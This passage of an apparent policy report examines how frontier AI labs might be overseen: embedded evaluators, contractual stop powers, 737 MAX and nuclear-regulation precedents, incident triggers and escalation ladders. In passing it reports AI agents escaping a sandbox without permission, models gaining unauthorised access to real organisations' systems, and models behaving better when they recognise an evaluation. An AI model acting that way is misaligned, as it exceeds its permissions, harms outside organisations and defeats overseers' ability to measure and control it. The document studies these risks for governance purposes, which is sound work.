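Gyges answered this before METR's team arrived at Anthropic, pointing out that METR had about 35 employees in all, while Anthropic had thousands. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a similar point in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time just keeping up with an employee's reading.

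After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI for six days in all. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. More time on site and better agents would help, but an overseer that relies on AI to read the evidence also has to check the AI's work.

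Gyges also doubts METR's independence. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts tokens, which are worth money. Gyges adds that $10 million of METR's recent funding came through a programme at RAND paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects the money was meant for METR all along but concedes he cannot prove it.

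The social ties are a weakness, and an accounting firm would have to treat some of them as conflicts of interest. But Gyges goes too far when he concludes that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR told the public in November that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, which a captive evaluator would have been more likely to leave out. Anthropic also requires METR to separate the team, so even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see what the six are doing. His objection that Anthropic could remove METR is harder to answer, because it would hold even if METR's staff had no friends at the company.

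### What "Who Can Say No?" would add

Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the evaluators in Anthropic's plan lack a bank supervisor's secure pay and power to give orders. A bank supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend or require the bank to raise more capital. In their view, an evaluator with a desk at the company and the right to publish is still an auditor, whose report arrives after the training run has finished. Anthropic admits that its comparison with bank supervision is imperfect.

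The criticism about authority applies to every AI evaluator in the table. The criticism about pay applies less to METR than to a commercial auditor, because METR takes no money from Anthropic for salaries. For METR, it matters more who can end the arrangement.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose to write the missing powers into a contract. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the evaluators. A concern would go first to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to its board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive could halt any action on a short, published list. The three suggested actions are starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate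 outside a closed test environment (a sandbox).

The last of these comes from the OpenAI incident, but the power to forbid agents to leave the sandbox would not have been enough there, because they left without permission. An evaluator would also have needed the authority to halt the evaluations. To know when to use it, the evaluator would have needed access to the strange traffic in May and the expertise to understand it, which OpenAI's own engineers did not have.

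The first objection the paper addresses is legal. A contract binds only those who sign it, and a laboratory that faces a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, and that the power to stop take effect only once enough laboratories have signed. They expect that lasting supervision will eventually need legislation. Amodei (2026) comes to a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a law.

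The paper cites the New York clearing house as a precedent for starting with a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, this association of banks examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the clearing house to settle payments with other banks. But an AI company needs no comparable service from its competitors, so the threat would have to come from its investors or suppliers, who profit when it grows.

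A supervisor would also depend on the laboratory's help to understand what the supervisor sees, and the people with the expertise to do the job have often worked for a laboratory or will do so later. The paper proposes declarations of interests, technical advice from elsewhere, and a waiting period for anyone moving between the supervisor and the laboratory. OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict disclosures and waiting periods. Excluding everyone with close ties to the industry would satisfy Gyges but might leave few people who can interpret a training log.

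Rosenbacke and colleagues would handle secrecy by letting the supervisor read the full record and publish a summary. This works better for an overseer with authority, such as a bank supervisor, who can act on a document that the public never sees. An evaluator whose only power is to publish loses some of that power with every redaction, so the gaps in METR's November report matter more than the same gaps would in a bank examination.

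The proposal acknowledges that there is no final checker to supervise the supervisor. The independent body would publish its funding, decisions and mistakes, and a supervisor would have to record its decisions not to act. Members of the body would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. No contributor could supply more than 20 per cent of the funding, so the body would need at least five contributors, which could include investors as well as laboratories.

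Under the proposal, the independent body is the last step in a dispute over a stop, and only it can extend an emergency stop. Yet the outline for the body rules out evaluating models and limits it to judging whether organisations have given clear answers about who holds control. Five to seven people with that remit would be poorly prepared to decide whether a training run is dangerous. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

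### The 737 MAX: authority without sight

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the authority that AI evaluators lack. No new airliner can carry passengers without its approval, and it can ground an entire fleet. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, but one of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA had long let manufacturers do part of its checking. Boeing selected employees who approved designs on the agency's behalf while remaining on Boeing's payroll. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. As the MAX project went on, the agency delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing, and eventually the approval of MCAS, the software at the centre of both crashes. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply upwards. It relied on one sensor at a time,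 and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and greatly increased how far it could move the horizontal stabiliser, the surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this result but did not tell the agency. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which pilots' manuals did not mention.

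After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA had the authority to ground the aircraft, but it instead issued instructions to pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, when most other countries already had.

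The employees who acted for the FAA were more like an AI lab's internal safety team than like METR, because they worked for the company they were checking. But the case shows the danger of letting a company control what information reaches the overseer, as OpenAI does when it approves the staff whom assessors may interview.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and must assign its own specialists to advise them. The law prohibits managers from pressuring these employees and provides for fines. The agency may not delegate approval of certain critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any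 system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. No embedded AI evaluator has a comparable legal right to be told about a danger.

Congress kept delegation, partly because the FAA could not easily have replaced so many specialists. An expert panel created by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make interference harder, but could still retaliate against the employees who acted for the FAA through their salaries and layoff rankings.

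## Safety targets and the triggers for stronger action

The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX in response to its own estimate of about 15 more fatal accidents. Such an estimate reliably leads to action only if someone has decided beforehand what level is too high and what must happen when it is reached. The trigger for action is often set beyond the safety target. An overseer that tolerates five incidents a month may wait for ten before acting, because a safe system can have seven in an unlucky month.

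### Four kinds of target

Some targets set a capability that a model must not reach until its developer has stronger safeguards. The AI research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A capability ceiling can prompt action before anyone is harmed, but someone has to measure the capability. In METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic, researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

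Other targets set how often a safeguard must work. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the AI company xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. xAI also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. Both targets are precise enough for anyone with the tests to check, but the MASK target is lax, because a model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time would pass.

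A target can also be a maximum number of incidents, such as the payment agent's limit of one unauthorised payment in 10,000. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Such a count becomes a target only once someone states how many cases are too many.

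Finally, a target can be a task with a date, such as hiring an auditor by 1 March. Dated tasks are the easiest targets to check, but a company can hire the auditor on time and ignore the audit. A better task includes a test of the result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched everything outsiders in its reward programme could find against its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with several months of outside findings on its biological filters. It set the goal and judged the result itself. Its next dated task is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

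Incident counts change only after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three indicators that change earlier: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. An overseer who saw the share rising in spring would have had time to ask for better monitoring. But nobody knows what percentage is dangerous, whereas an incident such as a stolen payment is clearly bad. Overseers therefore tend to want both kinds of indicator, much as nuclear regulators count a plant's unplanned shutdowns as well as its accidents.

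### A trigger in numbers

Suppose an agent handles 50,000 sessions a month and the overseer tolerates one incident per 10,000 sessions. An agent that exactly meets this target will average five incidents a month. The overseer decides to act if there are ten or more in a month.

If incidents occur independently, the monthly number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an average of λ incidents, the chance of exactly *k* is e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!. A false alarm happens when an agent with λ = 5 has ten or more incidents by bad luck. To find the chance of that, add up the chances of 0 to 9 incidents and subtract the total from one:

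P(10 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−5) 5^*k* / *k*! (for *k* = 0 to 9) ≈ 0.03

So the false alarm rate is about 3 per cent. If the agent's true incident rate has doubled, λ is 10, and the same calculation gives a 54 per cent chance that the overseer acts that month. If the rate has tripled, the chance is 93 per cent.

But the overseer checks every month, so over a year an agent that meets its target throughout has about a 32 per cent chance (1 − 0.968^12) of setting off at least one false alarm. Repeated checks also catch more real problems. If the rate doubles and stays there, the trigger has a 90 per cent chance of going off within three months.

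Moving the threshold improves one kind of error and worsens the other:

| Incidents needed to act | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Catches a doubled rate in a given month | Catches a tripled rate in a given month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | 82% | 78% | 98% |
| 10 | 3% | 32% | 54% | 93% |
| 13 | 0.2% | 2% | 21% | 73% |

The only way to reduce both errors at once is to collect more data. With 200,000 sessions, the overseer would expect 20 incidents and could act at 30, with a false alarm rate of about 2 per cent and a 96 per cent chance of catching a doubled rate. But this agent needs four months to complete that many sessions, and if its rate has doubled, it will cause about 40 incidents in that time.

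The right threshold depends on the response it triggers. If eight incidents lead only to a letter asking for an explanation, the overseer can accept sending a needless letter in most years. If the response is to withdraw the agent from thousands of customers, a threshold of 13 may be more sensible, even though it will often miss a doubling of the incident rate. The overseer should set these thresholds before it sees the data, because otherwise a company with 11 incidents could argue that the limit should have been 12.

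The calculation underestimates the rate of false alarms because it assumes that incidents are independent. Correlated faults make incidents cluster, so months with ten or more become more common even if the long-run average has not changed.

### Who decides that the trigger has gone off

An automatic trigger fixes the response in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a set level, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. Some banking laws likewise restrict a bank once its capital falls below a stated level. With a discretionary trigger, someone looks at the evidence and decides whether to act.

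Automatic triggers prevent the overseer from holding back, but they treat false alarms like real ones and miss any danger the rule doesn't cover. An overseer with discretion can handle both problems better, but can also easily delay. A sensible compromise is to require a decision without dictating the response. After ten incidents, for example, the overseer would have to choose a response within a week and publish its reasons if it chose to do nothing.

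Any trigger depends on somebody recognising what they have seen. OpenAI's engineers noticed warning signs in May 2026 but understood their significance only in July. Under a rule based on the number of incidents, the count for May would probably have been zero, because nobody had yet classified the signs as an incident. A rule based on unexplained observations could have worked sooner. If engineers had been required to report any unauthorised activity that they could not explain within seven days, an overseer would have heard about the signs by the first week of June. The overseer would also have had to read many reports of harmless oddities.

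### What would make a company stop

By December 2025 twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks, their own policies for handling the most severe risks. METR's comparison found conditions for halting release in nine of them and for halting development in eight. Six of the policies show how much the conditions differed:

| Company | Condition for stopping, as of December 2025 |
|---|---|
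| OpenAI | Halt development at a "Critical" capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards; the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release |
| Google DeepMind | No outside release of a model at a critical capability level until an internal body finds the safety case adequate |
| Meta | Stop development if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
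| Microsoft | Pause development and release if Microsoft identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate |
| Magic | Halt development if a model passes a benchmark threshold, such as 50% on a coding test, before tests for dangerous capabilities are ready |
| xAI | No release at or above 1 in 20 restricted questions answered, or a dishonesty rate of 1 in 2 |

Only xAI and Magic, a small coding company, gave numbers. The other four conditions depend on words such as "adequate" and "sufficiently", which the company interprets.

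*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most policies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry at once without any company breaking its policy.

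The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company could behave better or worse than its document. One of the study's authors also led the work it uses as a benchmark. Companies with only a few years' practice were bound to compare poorly with aviation. The more useful figure may be 54 per cent, triple the median, which a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

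One legitimate reason for vague wording is that a number chosen too early may be wrong. Ziosi and colleagues count the criteria for acceptable risk among the field's unsolved problems. But vague wording also protects companies, because a company that writes "as appropriate" is much harder to fine than one that writes "1 in 20". Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for the California law alongside its main policy.

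### A target its owner can rewrite

About two months after Anthropic's framework ranked first in that study, the company replaced it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger. In the 24 February 2026 version, Anthropic kept a list of what the whole industry ought to do but wrote that it could not commit to following the list on its own. It set public safety goals for itself, which were "not hard commitments", and would grade itself against them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous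 model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If the careful ones pause and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. That is a real problem, but it was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without an exception for this case. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises.

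On 10 February, according to the revision log of Anthropic (2026), the company judged that its new model had not crossed the existing threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that it had. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold, which had concerned the work of entry-level researchers, with the much higher one of doubling the pace of progress.

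Smaller revisions had followed the same pattern. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that in May 2025 the company released the first model to need its third level of protection before fully defining the fourth, although it had originally promised to define the fourth first. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in an October 2024 revision and that the old policy was outdated.

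Six months may well be a better interval than three, and Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of most revisions, which is how outsiders can trace these changes. But Anthropic missed the deadline and chose the new one itself. Under outside supervision, a developer could propose a revision, but the old target would apply until the overseer agreed to it.

Late in 2026 Anthropic slowed down, although no trigger required it to. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. It also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, adds that Anthropic will wait longer if its security and safety work is not good enough by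 then, and that it has moved dozens of technical staff to that work. As an experiment, after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable.

A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody else had seen the November date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The post's author does believe there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's team inside the company is well placed to check the dates, but it could not check whether the work was "good enough" unless Anthropic told it what that meant.

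### Meeting the number without meeting the aim

Instead of rewriting a target, a company can find a way to meet the number without making its system safer. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Once people have a reason to hit a measure, it stops being a good guide to what it measures. For example, a school judged on the share of pupils who reach a pass mark can concentrate on those just below it.

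A proposed capability ceiling for AI shows how this could happen without any cheating. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Laboratories would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

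IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. It could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the company.

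Combining measures makes safety targets harder to game, since a trick that improves one number may worsen another. But it does little to stop a company from gaming the judgments it makes itself. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

An AI model can also distort the measurement if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, have improved with model size, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also more aware of being evaluated, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. An overseer should therefore be careful about widening access based on an improved behaviour score, unless other evidence also suggests that the model behaves better.

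### Buffers that tighten with risk

A single threshold also gives a company a reason to stay just below it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes requirements that increase gradually with risk. The idea comes from the international Basel rules, under which banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. Instead of holding capital, an AI company would have to give a riskier model more independent audits, stricter isolation from networks, fewer tools and a slower rollout. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, and three metrics determine how strict the requirements are for each model.

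Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1, so its compute is multiplied by 0.08. If the company then connects the model to many more company systems and the model's reach rises to 0.5, the multiplier becomes 0.4. The score is five times as high and the requirements tighten, although nobody has shown that the model itself has changed.

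Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by testers who can only send the model questions count as 200, while 1,000 hours with full access to the model's internals count in full. The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently a model under pressure refuses, follows policy and restrains its use of tools. A model with few hours or a low robustness score needs larger buffers.

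Most of these requirements would depend on trailing averages, so a company would gain little from looking good on a single day. But averages react slowly. Suppose an overseer acts when the three-month average exceeds 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions. Monthly rates of 1, 1 and 5 average 2.3, so the overseer would not act despite the jump in the third month. Mehta therefore adds hard triggers that tighten controls at once, for instance when a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold that the overseer announced in advance. Requirements would also rise across the industry when capabilities were advancing fast. The coordinator would make that decision, prompted by a public index, and give reasons.

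Mehta considers gaming the design's most important structural weakness. Banks have lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models, and an AI company could do the same by underestimating a model's autonomy or reach. He proposes using standard tables to assign the factors, publishing the company's score beside the standard one, and conducting outside audits with penalties for misreporting.

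Some weaknesses would remain even if every company reported honestly. Autonomy and reach are measured relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry, so when a competitor releases a more autonomous model, an older model's score falls even though it is no less dangerous. A robustness score based on consistency will also be too high for a model that recognises the test and behaves well throughout it. The reach factor reduces the calculated risk of a model in a sealed test environment to almost nothing, so Mehta sets a minimum value for highly capable models, though someone still has to choose that minimum.

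The comparison with banks has limits too, as Mehta acknowledges. An auditor can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but no such accounts exist for AI capability. Capabilities can change within weeks, while credit cycles last years. A central bank can lend to a bank whose buffers have run out, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a misaligned system has spread. Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and tiers might give false assurance by making guesses look rigorous. He answers that the metrics are a first attempt, which pilot exercises should test and correct. Nobody has run those exercises yet, so an overseer could reasonably use the scores to decide which model to examine first, but not to decide that a model is safe.

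## The sequence of interventions

After a trigger goes off, the overseer has to decide how forcefully to intervene. The best-known advice for regulators, from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), is to start with persuasion, get tougher when a firm takes advantage of it, and ease off once the firm cooperates.

Part of their case comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. If the players meet repeatedly, a good strategy for the regulator is tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying whatever the firm did last. A regulator who plays this way loses only one round to a persistent cheat and never wastes money fighting a firm that is willing to comply.

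The rest of the case for starting gently comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He met managers who spent money on compliance even where nobody was ever prosecuted. Treating them as crooks insulted them and made them resist. Friendly inspectors also learned more. Mine safety managers would take an inspector aside, describe a danger that head office refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that documented it. An AI evaluator who relies on engineers to mention a failing monitor has the same reason to start gently.

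A regulator needs steps beyond persuasion, because a firm can delay by negotiating, which saves it money and may win it concessions. One example from Ayres and Braithwaite moves from persuasion to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally its permanent loss. The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows that. The regulator also needs to ease its response when a firm cooperates, because a firm that faces the same punishment whatever it does has no reason to cooperate.

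Ayres and Braithwaite also predicted that the more severe a regulator's final step is, the more cases it will resolve with its mildest ones. Earlier research on 96 Australian agencies had found a group of agencies that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these agencies got better results, and an agency that was afraid of its industry would also rarely use its powers.

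### Objections to starting gently

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the main criticisms of gradual escalation. A single severe harm may leave no time for mild measures. Returning to milder measures is hard in practice because punishment damages the relationship that persuasion needs. Some firms also respond more to their competitors than to any regulator, so gradual escalation is wasted on them.

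Firms can misread the signals as well. Baldwin and Black studied Britain's environment department and found that three kinds of body shared enforcement of cattle identification rules. A farmer who hears from all of them may not know whose warning matters. An AI developer that deals with private evaluators, several national institutes and a state regulator could be confused in the same way, or could claim to be. Firms may also dismiss a clear signal. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an American advocacy group, describes how the owner of a nuclear plant in Arizona dismissed the first signs of decline as isolated events and statistical flukes. The owner replaced the senior managers only after the plant had moved up several more levels of supervision.

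Another objection, which Baldwin and Black take from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, is about fairness. If the response depends on how well a firm cooperates, a polite firm that causes widespread harm may be treated more leniently than a rude one that commits a minor breach.

Braithwaite later revised the theory to address some of these problems. He still wanted regulators to begin with negotiation, but then to keep negotiating with well-meaning firms, deter calculating ones, and revoke the licences of those too incompetent or irrational to respond to either approach. This deals with firms that ignore pressure, but it requires the regulator to judge firms' motives, and a calculating firm has an incentive to appear well-meaning.

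The evidence for responsive regulation is limited. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker measured how firms perceived an agency's reactions during investigations. They found little tit for tat. Where it did occur, they found a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour and none that it improved their attitudes. In work on Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found better compliance management and better attitudes among businesses that saw the regulator as both strong and fair, but only a minority saw it as responsive in the theory's sense. The theory therefore has some support, but regulators have rarely followed it closely enough to test it properly. They may like it partly because it lets them judge when persuasion has failed.

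### What a distant sanction is worth

Suppose that the final sanction would cost a company $1 billion and lies four steps away. The overseer takes each step with probability *q*, and if it ever fails to take one, it drops the matter. The company's expected loss from ignoring the overseer is then

*q*^4 × $1 billion

The expected loss is $656 million at *q* = 0.9 but only $62.5 million at *q* = 0.5. If compliance costs $100 million, a company that cares only about money complies when *q*^4 exceeds 0.1, which means *q* must be above about 0.56. The threat is even weaker if the overseer always takes the first three steps but has only a one in twenty chance of taking the last, because the expected loss is then $50 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about AI, that a warning has little force if the recipient knows an order will never follow.

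The calculation assumes that the company decides only once whether to comply. A cleverer company would wait to see whether the overseer takes each step, and comply just before the last one. At *q* = 0.9, the chance that the overseer takes the first three steps is 0.9^3, or about 73 per cent, so the expected cost of this plan is $73 million. That is less than the $100 million cost of complying today, even though the final sanction is highly credible.

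The cure is to make the early steps cost something. By waiting for one more step, the company avoids the compliance cost *C* altogether if the overseer gives up, which has probability 1 − *q*. If the overseer goes ahead, the company pays the cost of the step, *c*. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

*qc* ≥ (1 − *q*)*C*, or *c* ≥ *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*

| Chance that the overseer takes each step | Expected loss from ignoring the overseer throughout | Cost each early step needs to make waiting pointless |
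|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $656 million | $11 million |
| 0.7 | $240 million | $43 million |
| 0.5 | $62.5 million | $100 million |

The early steps can therefore be mild if the overseer is reliable, but otherwise they need to cost the company as much as compliance would. These figures leave out what the company earns while it waits, which could be a lot for a popular AI model.

The threat weakens further as the sequence runs, because four steps of 60 days take 240 days. An overseer that had begun when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have reached the last step around December, after the company had released Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. By then, an order against the original model would have had almost no effect. The overseer would have to address its orders to the fault and the developer, so that a new version does not restart the sequence.

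### The ladder for American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a complete, published sequence of escalating interventions, the Reactor Oversight Process, since 2000. Plant owners submit nearly two dozen performance indicators every quarter, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), and NRC inspectors add their own findings. Each result gets a colour for its importance to safety: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. The colours determine the plant's column in a five-column table called the Action Matrix. The version below comes from the NRC manual chapter *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, issued on 14 May 2026.

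| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White faults that the owner found itself | Normal inspections |
| 2 | Any other White results | An extra inspection checks the owner's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | A broader inspection; the regional head or a deputy meets senior management |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | An improvement plan, an outside assessment of safety culture and a meeting with the commissioners; orders are possible |
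| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public | An order to shut down |

Some of the details would be worth copying for AI. If the owner discovers a White fault itself, the fault does not count against the plant, which rewards owners for looking for faults. After an indicator returns to Green, the owner must still pass the extra inspection before the plant can leave its column. For a plant in Column 4, the NRC puts in writing the actions needed to leave that column. The NRC normally expects a plant to pass through Column 4 before Column 5, but it can order a shutdown without waiting for that.

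Officials can depart from the table, but the agency's top manager must approve each exception and inform the commissioners. The NRC has publicly listed 23 exceptions since 2000, about one a year across roughly 100 reactors, so officials have mostly followed the rules. One exception came in February 2015, when the NRC moved the Monticello plant to Column 2 although the rules called for Column 4.

The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts moved up through most of these levels of oversight and later returned to the lowest. After a series of unplanned shutdowns in 2013, the NRC moved it to Column 3, and inspectors later found that its owner, Entergy, had not dealt with all the causes. A winter storm in January 2015 forced another shutdown and exposed a faulty safety relief valve. That September the NRC moved Pilgrim to Column 4, where it joined two reactors in Arkansas. An early 2017 table in the NRC's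 *Reactor Oversight Process* lists all three in that column. Pilgrim returned to Column 1 in March 2019.

Less than three months later, Entergy closed the plant permanently, mainly for financial reasons, as it had announced in October 2015. Pilgrim shows that escalating intervention can get a reluctant owner to make repairs, but it provides little evidence of whether the improvements would have lasted. The plant also took three and a half years to leave Column 4. The rules have since become milder. Persistent white findings could previously add up to Column 4, as Pilgrim's did, but under the May 2026 table no number of them takes a plant past Column 2.

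At Davis-Besse, in Ohio, the sequence of interventions never started. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* recounts that the plant had only Green results in the first quarter of 2002, so it looked like the top performer in the Midwest. That March, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had corroded a football-sized cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel liner less than a centimetre thick had been holding back the high-pressure cooling water. The plant stayed shut for two years.

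No indicator measured corrosion of the lid. The NRC knew that lids of this kind could crack, and its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. An AI developer could likewise score perfectly on every agreed measure while something unmeasured goes wrong.

This makes the latest changes to the process somewhat worrying. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to cut unnecessary burdens, and on 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for a leaner programme. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that these changes, combined with others from 2025 and some then proposed for security, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. Inspectors will also document fewer minor findings. Staff had proposed one combined engineering inspection a year, but the commissioners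 chose one every three years, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In April the commissioners also decided to phase out NRC-led security drills by 2028. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) explains that plant owners will then lead the drills while the NRC observes.

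The NRC's reason for reducing inspections is that plants perform much better than in 2000, and that some inspections took many hours and found very little. It is keeping two resident inspectors at each operating plant and has asked its staff to assess the combined effects by December 2028. The record supports fewer inspections of things that rarely go wrong. But Davis-Besse had an excellent record too, and fewer engineering inspections mean fewer chances to notice a fault that the indicators do not cover.

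### A ladder for AI

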